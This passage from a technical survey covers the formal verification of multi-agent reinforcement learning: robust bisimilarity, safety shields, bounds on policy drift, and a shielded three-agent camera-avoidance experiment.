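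Fatmi and colleagues proved in 2025 that the distance between robustly bisimilar states is continuous, so it stays close to 0 if the errors in the transition probabilities are small enough. The copies meet within some fixed number of steps with probability close to 1. Small errors only slightly change the probabilities of runs of that length, so the copies still meet with probability close to 1. After that, they can make identical moves forever, because they are in the same state and follow the same transition probabilities, whether true or estimated.

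*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proved the converse, which had been a conjecture. If two bisimilar states are not robustly bisimilar, then under every pairing the copies have a positive chance of never meeting. The proof gives each state its own small probability of moving to a state with a different label. If the copies never meet, these differences have unlimited time to take effect. For example, suppose two looping states escape to a common state with probabilities 3ε and 4ε per step. Under the best pairing, both copies escape together with probability 3ε per step and only one escapes with probability ε, so they eventually separate with probability ε/(4ε) = 1/4, however small ε is.

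The distance between two bisimilar states is therefore continuous exactly when they are robustly bisimilar, which an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. The 2026 paper extends the result to states s and t that are not bisimilar. Their distance is continuous exactly when some pairing makes the copies meet with probability 1 − δ(s, t). Under such a pairing, the copies almost surely either meet or reach states with different labels.

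This matters to a designer who wants to reuse one state's results for another. In an example by Fatmi and colleagues, state s has a computed distance of 0.05 from both t and u. A small error increases the distance to t in proportion to the error, but raises the distance to u to 1. If the designer can tolerate a difference of 0.1, the results for s remain usable for t as long as the error is below 0.05, but any error makes them unsafe to use for u.

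### Quotient sizes on standard models

To find out how common fragile equivalences are, Fatmi and colleagues added robust bisimilarity to the model checker PRISM and ran it on 170 Markov chains. The models came from a standard benchmark collection and from Java implementations of randomised algorithms. For ten models the computation ran out of memory. The other 160 belong to 13 families, and in nine of these the ordinary and the robust quotient had the same size. The differences in the other four ranged from one state to tens of thousands:

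| Model | States | Ordinary quotient | Robust quotient | Time for robust quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer, property 4 | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 | 103 seconds |
| File transfer, property 1 | 5,192 | 2,633 | 3,147 | 0.2 seconds |
| Anonymity protocol | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 | 49 minutes |
| Set isolation | 8,196 | 19 | 27 | 22 seconds |
| Oscillators | 6,436 | 5,148 | 5,149 | 0.1 seconds |

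The two file-transfer rows are for the same protocol, which sends a file in pieces and retries when a piece is lost. Only the labels differ, because each property needs its own labels. With the labels for property 4, ordinary bisimulation shrinks the model by a factor of about 325, and robust bisimulation shrinks it by a factor of less than 2. For the anonymity protocol Crowds, the factors are about 1,370 and 2.9.

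Savings like these made bisimulation attractive in the first place. In *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking* (2007), Katoen, Kemna and colleagues measured them on several models, including the same version of Crowds with 111,294 states. For a property about whether an attacker identifies the sender, the quotient had 153 states, and building and checking it took about a sixth of the time needed for the full model. The largest version of Crowds shrank from 2.5 million states to 221. But a model of a workstation cluster shrank only by half when the states kept all their labels, and for a long-run property the smaller model took longer to check than the full one.

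Part of the saving depends on probabilities that are exactly zero. Before they refine the partition, Katoen and colleagues can collapse all states from which the event of interest is impossible. Ordinary bisimulation also merges these dead ends if their labels agree, but robust bisimulation keeps separate dead ends apart because copies of the system started in them never meet. This probably explains some of the large differences in the table. Collapsing the dead ends is safe if the designer knows from the system's construction that the event is impossible there. Copies that reach the collapsed state then meet, which may make the robust quotient smaller too.

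Robust bisimilarity is more useful for detecting fragile equivalences than for saving time. Computing its quotient of the Crowds model took 49 minutes, whereas Katoen and colleagues checked a property on the full model in 0.8 seconds on a computer from the 2000s. The worst-case running time for n states grows as n⁶, which rules out the algorithm for a game with hundreds of millions of states. A designer could still run it on a small version of the model to see which merges depend on exact probabilities.

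The continuity experiments in the 2026 paper are smaller still, because they need the distance between every pair of states. Among the models where the ordinary and robust quotients differ, the largest that Fatmi and colleagues could handle had 173 states. The share of pairs with a continuous distance ranged from 8% for a version of the file-transfer protocol to 95% for the oscillators. In the file-transfer and anonymity protocols, most of the continuous pairs have distance 1, which cannot increase. On all but one benchmark, checking continuity took less time than computing the distances. For the Crowds model with 77 states, checking continuity took 8 seconds and computing the distances took 127 seconds.

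### Abstract games with estimated probabilities

These jumps can affect properties without a time limit, such as P≤0.05 [F collision]. For a fixed horizon k, the k-step bound still applies, and it shrinks to 0 as the error does. Jaeger and colleagues show that a discounted distance, in which later differences count less, is also continuous. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an escape probability of one in a million gives a distance of about 0.0001, instead of 1 without discounting. The probability of an eventual collision is still 1, however, so the small distance does not bound it. None of the distances that Jaeger and colleagues examine is both continuous and a reliable bound on the error in all long-run properties.

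Even robust bisimilarity does not show that the estimated model is close to the real one, because it compares two states under the same true probabilities. Suppose both robots always yield in the example where they change lanes at random, and the left lane has an undetected collision probability of one in a million. Copies of the system that start in different lanes soon reach the same state, so the distance between the lanes is at most about two in a million, and the designer was right to treat them alike. But robots that start in either lane eventually collide with probability 1, while the estimated model gives 0.

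Checking the full estimated model would give the same wrong answer, so merging adds no error in this case. Fragile merging does harm when the designer uses one state to represent another, for example by measuring collisions only in the right lane and applying the result to the left. If the robots stay in their lanes, the measurements may miss a risk that exists only on the left.

Long-run guarantees can survive estimation if the designer knows which transitions are possible. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved this for games in which two players move at the same time. Suppose the estimated and true games have the same n states and the same possible transitions, and every estimated probability is right up to a factor of 1 + r. Then the probability that a player can guarantee for a long-run property, such as avoiding a collision forever,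 differs between the games by at most

(1 + r)²ⁿ − 1.

The same bound holds for the two Markov chains that a fixed memoryless joint policy induces, so it also covers guarantees for a single policy. With r = 0.01, the bound is 0.041 for a game with two states, but for 35 or more states it exceeds 1 and is useless. A small absolute error is not enough, because the relative error can still be large. The two models of the robots that wait until they collide or dock allowed the same transitions and had an absolute error of 0.002, but their collision probabilities per step differed by a factor of three, which explains the large long-run difference.

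Chatterjee's theorem is compatible with the jump in the coin example because it covers one property at a time, and only properties that a finite automaton can recognise. As the bias shrinks, the probability of any such property approaches its value for the fair coin, but a property that counts more tosses can still distinguish the coins. A single property is enough if it can count without limit. In an example by Fatmi and colleagues, the lead of tails over heads grows without limit with probability 1 for every bias towards tails, and with probability 0 for the fair coin. PCTL cannot count tails unless the model's states record the count, so such jumps matter less for the formulas considered here than a missing transition does. Chatterjee shows that the theorem fails if the error adds a transition, using an example in which a loop gains an exit.

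Robust bisimilarity applies only to Markov chains. A designer can use it in a game after fixing a joint policy, but the answer may change with the policy, as it did for the lanes. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension to MDPs or Markov games, and the nearest recent work addresses other parts of the problem. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, recast computing distances between MDP states as a problem about MDPs with uncertain probabilities, which gives a faster algorithm in practice. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, build the uncertainty into the game and extend PRISM-games to check such games. With their method, a designer can test whether a guarantee for the abstract game still holds when the game's probabilities contain errors, but not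 whether the concrete states behind each abstract state were similar enough to merge.

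## Proofs about the policy: any policy, an enforced policy, or one that drifts

Even if the abstract game matches the concrete one perfectly, the trained networks may behave differently from the policy that the model checker examined. They are still covered by a guarantee for all policies, and by a guarantee for one policy if a shield forces them to follow it. Without a shield, the possible error depends on how often the networks deviate from that policy and over how many steps.

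### Any policy

With a traffic light that stops the robots from going at the same time, the abstract game satisfies P≤0.05 [F≤5 collision] under all policies. If the abstract game is a quotient of the concrete game or simulates it, the bound transfers to every concrete policy, including one formed by trained networks. The robots then collide within five crossings with probability at most 0.049. This argument doesn't depend on the reward, the training algorithm or the network's architecture.

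The networks may even treat merged states differently. Without the traffic light, the bound for all policies is 0.41. In the game where the lane changes at random, suppose the robots start on the left, both go when they are in the left lane, and both yield when they are in the right. They then collide within five crossings with probability 0.32, which is still within the bound.

However, the networks must be policies of the concrete game. They may choose only actions that the game contains, and they may not use information that helps predict the next state but is missing from the game. For example, suppose one robot, picked at random before each crossing, carries a load. A robot that goes alone collides with probability 0.02 if it has the load and never otherwise. A game that omits the load gives a collision probability of 0.01, whichever robot goes. But networks that sense the load and always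 send the loaded robot collide with probability 0.02 per crossing, or 0.096 within five crossings.

### Formulas that only promise a good policy

Inheritance fails for some formulas that negate a probability operator. Without the traffic light, ¬P>0.05 [F≤5 collision] is true in the game because a safe policy exists, but it is false in the Markov chain of two robots that always go.

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a fragment of PCTL, called safe PCTL, that avoids this problem. It allows negation only in front of labels and only lower bounds on probabilities. Its path operators are "next" and "weak until", which is like "until" but is also true if the first condition holds forever. The bound P≤0.05 [F collision] can be rewritten in safe PCTL as a lower bound of 0.95 on the probability of never colliding.

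If a formula of this kind holds under all policies, it holds under each one, even when it is nested. A state that satisfies the inner formula under all policies also satisfies it under the learned policy. Fixing a policy can therefore only add states that satisfy the inner formula, so the probability in the outer formula cannot fall.

Negation causes a further problem when a formula contains several probability operators. Let the label "across" mean that both robots have crossed. If both go at the first crossing, they get across with probability 0.9 and collide with probability 0.1. The game satisfies

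¬P>0.05 [F≤1 collision] ∧ ¬P<0.9 [F≤1 across],

because yielding makes the first part true and going makes the second part true. No single policy achieves both. Ohlmann and colleagues point out that model checking may use a different policy for each operator, whereas a controller has to satisfy the whole formula with one.

The safest policy doesn't always satisfy a nested formula, even when another policy does. Ohlmann and colleagues give an example in which a run must, with probability at least 7/12, stay in states from which the probability of avoiding danger is at least 7/12. One policy avoids danger with probability 3/4, but half of its runs enter a state where that probability drops to 1/2, so it fails the formula. Another avoids danger with probability 2/3 and satisfies the formula, because only a third of its runs enter a state where the probability is below 7/12. For a part of safe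 PCTL, their algorithm finds a suitable policy whenever some policy can exceed every threshold by a small margin, and the guarantee covers only the policy it finds.

### Enforcing the verified policy

A shield can make the agents follow a verified abstract policy. At each step, it does the following:

1. It reads the concrete state and determines its class.
2. It looks up the abstract policy's choice for that class, together with any memory the policy uses.
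3. It determines which concrete joint actions match that choice, meaning that they lead to every class with the same probability as the abstract action.
4. If the proposed joint action matches, the shield lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes one that does.

By induction, every sequence of classes then has the same probability as under the verified policy, so the verified bound holds for the shielded networks. For the go/yield policy, the shield only has to make robot 2 yield whenever it proposes to go. The shield can leave robot 1 free to choose, because the risk falls if robot 1 yields too.

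The check requires the correct class and the correct transition probabilities. When safety means never entering a bad state, a simpler lookup is enough. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) proves that a shield computed for the cells of a grid is also safe for the concrete system when applied by looking up each state's cell. The abstract model must include every cell that any state in the current cell can reach. This requirement can make a poorly chosen grid useless. In one of the paper's examples, a point circles an obstacle forever at a constant distance, but on a coarse grid of squares every cell is classified as unsafe. On a grid based on angle and distance, only the cells that the obstacle touches are unsafe.

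When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learned estimate has to replace them. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) relies on such an estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. The theory covers only deterministic environments.

A randomised policy needs a stronger check. Suppose the verified policy has each robot toss a fair coin to choose between "go" and "yield", which gives a risk of 0.141 over five crossings. The policy allows both actions, so a shield that checks only individual actions never intervenes, even if both robots always go and collide with probability 0.41. The shield must therefore control the probabilities of the actions, for example by tossing the coins itself.

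If the shield is removed after training, the proof no longer applies. Suppose robot 2 keeps proposing to go and the shield keeps making it yield. Robot 2 then receives the reward for yielding, which gives it no incentive to change its proposal. Without the shield, it would go at every crossing, and the risk would rise from 0.049 to 0.41. Other shields remove forbidden actions from the network's choices. Training then never tests those actions, so the network's scores for them are arbitrary. For this reason, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a shield as restricting the agent both during learning and at test time.

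### Shields that allow some risk

If the verified policy fixes every action, the agents have nothing left to learn. Many shields therefore allow any action whose risk is low enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues compute the risks in a small part of the MDP relevant to safety. In tests on Pac-Man and service robots, their shielded agents needed far fewer episodes to learn.

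Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that builds such shields for MDPs and for games in which players take turns. The user supplies an abstract model, a safety property, a threshold and a function that translates each observation into an abstract state. The tool computes the risk of every action,

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′),

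where m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. In a game, m(s′) assumes that the opponents do their worst. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at most the threshold. If there are none, it allows the ones with the lowest risk.

Pranger and Könighofer test the tool in two grid worlds and average the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent must reach a goal without slipping into lava. With a shield threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second world, an adversary patrols the grid. With a shield threshold of 0, the agent learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

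According to Pranger and Könighofer, the shield provably enforces the threshold. That is true of each action's risk, but the total risk can be much higher. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield lets one robot go at every crossing, since the risk is 0.01 if both robots yield from then on. But the robots don't have to yield afterwards, and if they take the same risk at every crossing, they collide with probability 0.18 within 20 crossings and with probability 1 if the number of crossings is unlimited.

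Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both make every policy meet the bound and avoid interfering with policies that already do. In their example with a bound of 0.5, two robots meet once, in the left or the right lane with equal probability, and a reckless move in either lane always causes a collision. A policy that is reckless in only one lane meets the bound, but one that is reckless in both always causes a collision. When a policy makes a reckless move in the left lane, the shield cannot determine what that policy would have done in the right lane.

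A safe shield must therefore block some safe policies. Heck and colleagues describe one that assumes the worst about all the situations it does not observe. It guarantees the bound, but in their experiments it blocked about as much as a classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk at all. A better approach starts with a classical shield and adds choices from a log of the agent's behaviour, one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the bound. The table gives their results for an agent that ignores safety and a bound of 0.2. The percentages are the shares of the agent's choices that each shield allowed:

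| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Threshold per action | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

The per-action threshold failed to enforce the bound in two of the three tasks. The shield built from a log always enforced it and was more permissive than the classical shield. Another version learns during operation, but it may change only between episodes, because changes during an episode can let unsafe policies through. Heck and colleagues assume the shield has the full MDP and leave the use of a quotient to future work. A designer who verifies only an abstract game would need that extension.

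### Shields for separate agents

A shield that receives all proposed actions can enforce the rule "never both go" directly. If each robot has its own shield and the shields cannot communicate, each shield must account for the other robot possibly going, so both robots have to yield forever.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem with contracts. A contract gives each agent an obligation, such as "robot 2 always yields", and together the obligations must imply the safety requirement for the whole team. Robot 1's shield can then let robot 1 proceed, because robot 2's shield enforces the obligation to yield.

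The obligations may depend on one another, so the method checks them together. It adds each obligation's status to the game state and removes every state in which an obligation has failed. In each remaining state, it looks for a set of allowed actions for each agent such that every combination of their allowed actions leads only to remaining states. It removes states without such sets and repeats the search until nothing changes. If the initial state remains, the method certifies the contract, and each agent's shield enforces that agent's set. The agents don't need to communicate while acting, provided each can work out its own set from what it has observed.

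Adalat and colleagues prove that no run can violate the safety requirement as long as every action comes from these sets. During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified contracts and favours those with the highest team reward. It may switch contracts only between episodes, and the shields must stay on throughout each episode.

The experiments covered six cooperative tasks. In three of these, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the team's requirement. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to the goal, and the runner must always have a way back. An ordinary shield has to keep the runner away from the doors, because the others might leave their plates. A contract obliges the other two to stay until the runner reaches the goal. Where ordinary shields were available, contracts raised the reward close to that of a central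 controller. The number of certified contracts ranged from 1 of 2 candidates in the door task to 390 of 4,097 in a food-gathering task.

This guarantee rules out violations completely, so it is not a PCTL probability bound. The abstraction therefore only has to preserve the relevant labels and which transitions are possible, not exact probabilities. The guarantee still holds if the probabilities are slightly wrong, but not if a transition is missing. It also cannot allow a 5% chance of violation. If a robot that goes alone can still collide with probability 0.01, the only certified contract against collisions makes both robots yield. Adalat and colleagues name probabilistic obligations as future work.

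### A policy that drifts

Without a shield, a proof needs a limit on how far the learned policy π can depart from the verified policy π*. In a state s, their total variation distance is

δ(s) = ½ Σₐ | π(a | s) − π*(a | s) |,

where the sum runs over all joint actions. Let the policy deviation δ be the largest δ(s) over all reachable states. By the coupling lemma, which *MINT* (2026) gives in its background material, one can draw an action from each policy together so that they differ with probability exactly δ(s).

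Now run both policies in the same game from the same state, drawing the actions together in this way and sharing random numbers for the transitions, as in the proof for ε-bisimulation. The runs stay identical until the actions first differ, which happens with probability at most δ at each step. They therefore remain identical for k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵏ. The probability of any event that depends only on these k steps differs between the policies by at most

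1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ.

Only states that the verified policy can reach matter, because the argument stops at the first step where the two policies differ. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a well-known training algorithm, uses the same argument in its proof that a new policy improves on the old one.

The bound extends to a concrete game that differs slightly from the abstract one. Suppose each joint action leads to related next states with probability at least 1 − ε, as under an ε-bisimulation that holds for every action. In each concrete state, compare the network with the verified policy's choice for that state's class. The runs stay related if the actions agree and the next states are related, so the difference after k steps is at most

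1 − ((1 − δ)(1 − ε))ᵏ.

The simulation lemma in reinforcement learning covers the part of this error that comes from the model when the policy is held fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) includes a version called the value difference lemma.

Suppose robot 1 always goes and robot 2 should always yield, but robot 2's network goes with probability 0.1. The collision probability per crossing rises from 0.01 to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. Over five crossings, it rises from 0.049 to 1 − 0.981⁵ ≈ 0.091. The bound on this increase is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 0.415 if the model also has an error of ε = 0.002. The bound is loose because it counts every wrong action as a collision. It would be exact if every wrong action caused a collision and the verified policy never caused one.

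The performance difference lemma, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* takes from earlier work by Kakade and Langford, leads to a tighter bound. It measures how much risk each action of the learned policy adds if the verified policy takes over immediately afterwards. Averaging this over the learned policy's runs and summing over all steps gives exactly the difference in total risk. If no single wrong action can add more than c to the risk, the total rise is at most kδc. For the robots, going when it should yield adds at most 0.09, so c = 0.09:

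| Probability that robot 2 goes | True risk over five crossings | Upper limit from the coupling bound | Upper limit from kδc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0494 | 0.0540 | 0.0495 |
| 0.01 | 0.0533 | 0.0980 | 0.0535 |
| 0.1 | 0.0915 | 0.4585 | 0.0940 |

Only the network in the first row satisfies the five-crossing property, and only the tighter bound proves that it does. The designer must calculate c from the model to use that bound, but needs only δ to use the coupling bound.

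A tighter bound is also possible when deviations are frequent but small. Suppose the verified policy makes robot 2 toss a fair coin, and the network goes with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Over 100 crossings, the coupling bound allows a difference of 0.63. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives a bound from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If the divergence per step is at most d, the probabilities differ by at most √(kd/2) over k steps. Here d ≈ 0.0002, so the bound is 0.1. It grows only with the square root of the horizon, but it helps little when the network often takes actions that the verified policy never takes.

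Without a step bound, k can grow indefinitely, and 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ approaches 1 for every positive δ. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a parallel result about the theory behind *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which limits how far each training update can move the policy. This limit shrinks to zero when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Collisions don't become less serious with time, so a long-run safety guarantee needs another assumption. If runs under the verified policy end after E(N) steps on average, the difference is at most δ · E(N), by the same argument as for model errors.

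### Several agents that drift

If n agents randomise independently and agent i deviates by at most δᵢ, all of them agree with the verified policy with probability at least (1 − δ₁) · … · (1 − δₙ). The joint deviation is therefore at most

1 − (1 − δ₁) · … · (1 − δₙ).

For two agents this is δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂, the expression that *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) uses. Small deviations add up quickly in a large team. If ten agents each deviate by 0.01, the joint deviation can be 0.096, and the bound over five steps is 0.39.

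More deviation can reduce risk. If robot 1 also deviates, by yielding with probability 0.1, the limit on the rise in risk increases from 0.41 to 0.65. But the actual risk falls from 0.091 to 0.083, because robot 1 now sometimes yields when robot 2 wrongly goes.

The formula fails if the agents' random choices are linked. Suppose the verified policy has each robot toss its own fair coin, but both networks use the same random seed. Each robot still goes half the time, so δ₁ = δ₂ = 0. But either both go or both yield, and the risk over five crossings rises from 0.141 to 0.226. The designer has to compare the joint action probabilities, because testing each network separately would not detect the link.

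### Average deviation

The largest deviation over all reachable states is hard to find, because no test can cover every state of a large game. It is also a poor measure when the network and the verified policy are both deterministic, because a disagreement in even one reachable state makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless.

The average deviation is often more informative. In the coupling argument, the runs first separate at step t with probability at most the average of δ(s) over the states that the verified policy visits at that step. The sum of these averages over k steps bounds the total difference. *FR-LUX* (2025), a paper on managing investment portfolios, proves this step by step. One can also average over the states that the learned policy visits, as *COBALT* (2026) does for rewards using the performance difference lemma.

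Suppose a network follows the verified policy except when a battery is almost empty, which happens at one crossing in 1,000. The largest deviation is 1, but the average is 0.001, so the risk over five crossings can rise by at most 0.005. The designer can estimate the average from recorded runs, with some sampling error. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds only for runs that start in the same way as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover a robot that starts with an almost empty battery. If the deviation is δ = 0.1 in every state, the average also gives a limit of 0.5, which is slightly worse than the 0.41 given by the largest deviation.

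The runs must come from the learned or the verified policy, because an average over other data, such as runs from early in training, may miss the states that matter. In imitation learning, where a network copies an expert, a similar bound on a penalty summed over all steps grows with the square of the horizon, because one mistake can affect every later step. For a single event such as a collision, the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon.

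### Why reward and training loss are not enough

A high reward limits neither the largest nor the average deviation from the verified policy. Suppose the team earns 1 for each robot that gets across and loses 5 for a collision. The go/yield policy then earns 0.94 per crossing on average, but two robots that both go earn 1.3. Successful training would therefore lead the robots away from the verified policy and raise their risk of a collision over five crossings from 0.049 to 0.41. If the robots instead swap roles, so that robot 2 goes and robot 1 yields, the reward and the risk stay the same, but the deviation is 1. The same problem occurred in practice in Pranger and Könighofer's lava world, where the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

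The loss in reinforcement learning usually measures how well a network predicts or improves its reward, so a low loss does not limit the deviation either. Some algorithms restrict how far each update can move the policy, but they measure the distance from the previous policy, not from the verified one. In its experiments, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits the average KL divergence to 0.01 per update. This allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.07, so after 15 updates the limits add up to more than 1, the largest total variation distance possible.

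An exception is a loss that measures how well the network imitates the verified policy. If that policy is deterministic and the network chooses the same action in state s with probability 1 − δ(s), the cross-entropy loss in s is −ln(1 − δ(s)), which is at least δ(s). An average loss of 0.001 therefore means that the network's average probability of deviating from the verified policy is at most 0.001 over the states where the designer measured the loss. Those states must come from new runs of one of the two policies, because the network may have memorised its training data.

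## An experiment with three learning agents

El Mqirmi and colleagues proposed checking a small game and training agents in a large one under a shield. They claim a formal guarantee that the agents meet their PCTL constraints during and after training. Part of that claim follows from their theorem, and part rests on a single experiment.

### Earlier methods without a preservation proof

The method and the test environment come from earlier work on a single agent. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, trained an agent to collect flags in a building where cameras watch some of the doorways. The full model has 14,976 states. They built an abstract MDP with 448 states by hand, using one state for each combination of a location and the flags collected so far. They then generated 10,000 abstract policies at random and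 used the model checker PRISM to find the 14 that met the requirements of reaching the goal with probability at least 0.75 and collecting more than two flags on average. For three of these policies, they trained an agent that had to follow the abstract policy from room to room but could otherwise choose its path. The trained agents reached the goal with probabilities of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.78, the same values PRISM had computed.

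Mason and colleagues did not prove that results for the abstract model also hold for the learning agents. Each camera's detection probability varies across its doorway, but the abstract model uses only the lowest value, assuming that the agent will learn to pass at the safest spot. They warn that an agent that has not learned this may be unsafe. For example, an agent that twice passes a camera with a detection probability of 0.05 gets through undetected with probability 0.9025. If it passes in full view both times, where the detection probability is 0.15, its probability of getting through falls to 0.7225, below the required 0.75.

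A parallel project extended the approach to teams. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, simulated two robots patrolling a nuclear plant. The robots must visit every room three times, including one that is highly radioactive. PRISM produced a plan that limits both battery use and the risk of radiation damage, and the robots then learned by trial and error within that plan for 200 episodes. They never exceeded the risk limit, and they met the battery limit from very early on. Robots without a plan needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol consistently, and their final policy still violated the battery limit. Riley and colleagues note that the guarantees apply to the model PRISM analysed and may not hold if that model omits something relevant.

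El Mqirmi and colleagues aimed to remove this weakness with an algorithm that derives the abstract game from the concrete one and a proof that the two games satisfy the same formulas.

### Options and the abstract Markov game

An agent moves one grid cell at a time in the concrete game, but in the abstract game it chooses options, which are actions that last several steps, such as "go from hall B to room B". An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a set of states in which it ends. Options can take different numbers of steps, so an agent that finishes early waits for the others before the team chooses its next joint option.

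An abstract state combines concrete states with the same labels. The probability that a joint option o leads from the abstract state C to the abstract state D is a weighted average over the members of C:

P(C, o, D) = Σ w(s) · P(s, o, D).

If the states in C are bisimilar, P(s, o, D) is the same for all of them and the weights w(s) don't matter. Otherwise the weighted average may be wrong for every state in C.

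The relation between the two games is a stutter bisimulation, which ignores how many steps a run spends in a class. El Mqirmi and colleagues require every state of each game to have a partner in the other game with the same labels. For every joint action in one of the two states, the partner must have a joint option that leads to each class with the same probability. Under a branching condition, a run may pass only through the class where it started and the class where it ends during the option.

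Their main result, Theorem 3.5, is that two games related in this way satisfy the same formulas of weak PCTL, the part of PCTL without "next" and "bounded until".

The branching condition is difficult to enforce on learning agents. Suppose a joint option takes two agents from a hall into a room. If one enters first, the game passes through a state with one agent in the room and the other in the hall, which belongs to neither permitted class. The agents must therefore step through the door at the same time. They can, because an agent may always wait, but a shield that enforced this would intervene constantly. El Mqirmi and colleagues instead use a relaxed relation for the shield, in which each agent's labels may change at a different time. Labels that the whole team shares, such as the flags collected, may also change at a separate time.

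The relaxed relation preserves a weak PCTL formula if the formula refers only to the labels of one agent, contains only one label, or has "eventually" as its only path operator (Theorem 3.7).

The rule for "eventually" covers some formulas that the relaxed relation does not preserve. For example, agent 1 may always enter the room before agent 2 in one game, while in another they can also enter together. The relaxed relation holds between these games, but "with probability 1, agent 1 is at some point in the room while agent 2 is in the hall" is true only in the first. The proof compares two runs only at the states where an option begins or ends, so it misses the state in between.

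This error does not affect the experiment, because its constraints concern only being captured and reaching the goal. An agent that is captured or at the goal stays that way, so if all three agents are captured at some point during an option, they are still captured when it ends.

### The building and the training

Three agents try to collect six flags and reach a goal area. Cameras watch four doorways, and the detection probability depends on whether an agent passes in direct view, in partial view or hidden:

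| Doorway | Direct | Partial | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A and room A | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Hall B and room B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hall B and room C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Room C and room E | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

If a camera detects an agent, the agent is captured and its part in the mission ends. The probability of capture must be below 0.15 for agent 1 and below 0.3 for each of agents 2 and 3, and the probability that all three are captured must be below 0.15. The performance requirements include a probability of at least 0.8 that all three agents reach the goal, and an expected team reward of at least 7, with one point for each flag and one for each agent that reaches the goal.

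El Mqirmi and colleagues use two abstract games with the same states and options. Agents always pass cameras in direct view in the "safe" game and always pass them hidden in the "optimal" game. The model checker Storm tests the safety constraints on the safe game and the performance requirements on the optimal one. Of 1,000 abstract joint policies, one met all the constraints. Under that policy, agent 1's probability of capture is zero, so agent 1 presumably never passes a camera.

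The agents then learned to carry out this policy in the concrete game by deep Q-learning, each using its own neural network to estimate the future reward of each action. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. El Mqirmi and colleagues repeated it five times and tested each result 10,000 times.

During training, a shield blocked every action that the abstract policy did not allow. A blocked agent stayed where it was and received a reward of −1, and an agent that completed an option received +1. El Mqirmi and colleagues expected the agents to learn the restrictions from the penalty, and they switched the shield off for the tests.

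### Measured capture rates

The table compares the probabilities from the abstract games with the measured ones. El Mqirmi and colleagues do not list capture probabilities for the optimal game, but every run that follows the policy to its end finishes in capture or at the goal, so the second row is one minus the probability of reaching the goal.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
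| Verified, cameras passed in direct view | 0 | 0.297 | 0.176 |
| Abstract policy, cameras passed hidden | 0 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Trained with the shield, tested without it | 0 | 0.118 | 0.052 |
| Trained and tested without the shield | 0 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| Plain deep Q-learning | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Random actions with the shield | 0 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| Random actions without the shield | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.519 |

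The agents trained with the shield met every constraint. Their capture rates were far below the verified bounds and close to the values for hidden passage, so they evidently learned where camera coverage was weakest. The team earned an average reward of 7.70, almost the 7.80 that Storm computed for the optimal game.

The clearest evidence for the shield comes from untrained agents taking random actions. Each was captured in about half of the runs without the shield, but stayed well within the limits with it. Slow progress may explain part of this improvement. Agent 2's capture rate of 0.104 is lower than the rate for passing every camera on its route while hidden, so in some runs it probably ran out of time before reaching its last camera.

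The evidence that the shield makes the final policy safer is much weaker. In a second experiment, El Mqirmi and colleagues let agents violate the abstract policy but ended the episode with a penalty when they did. They kept the reward for completing options. These agents were captured about as often as those trained with the shield, and they also met every constraint. The two groups differed during training, when the agents without a shield reached an unsafe state in 61% of the episodes.

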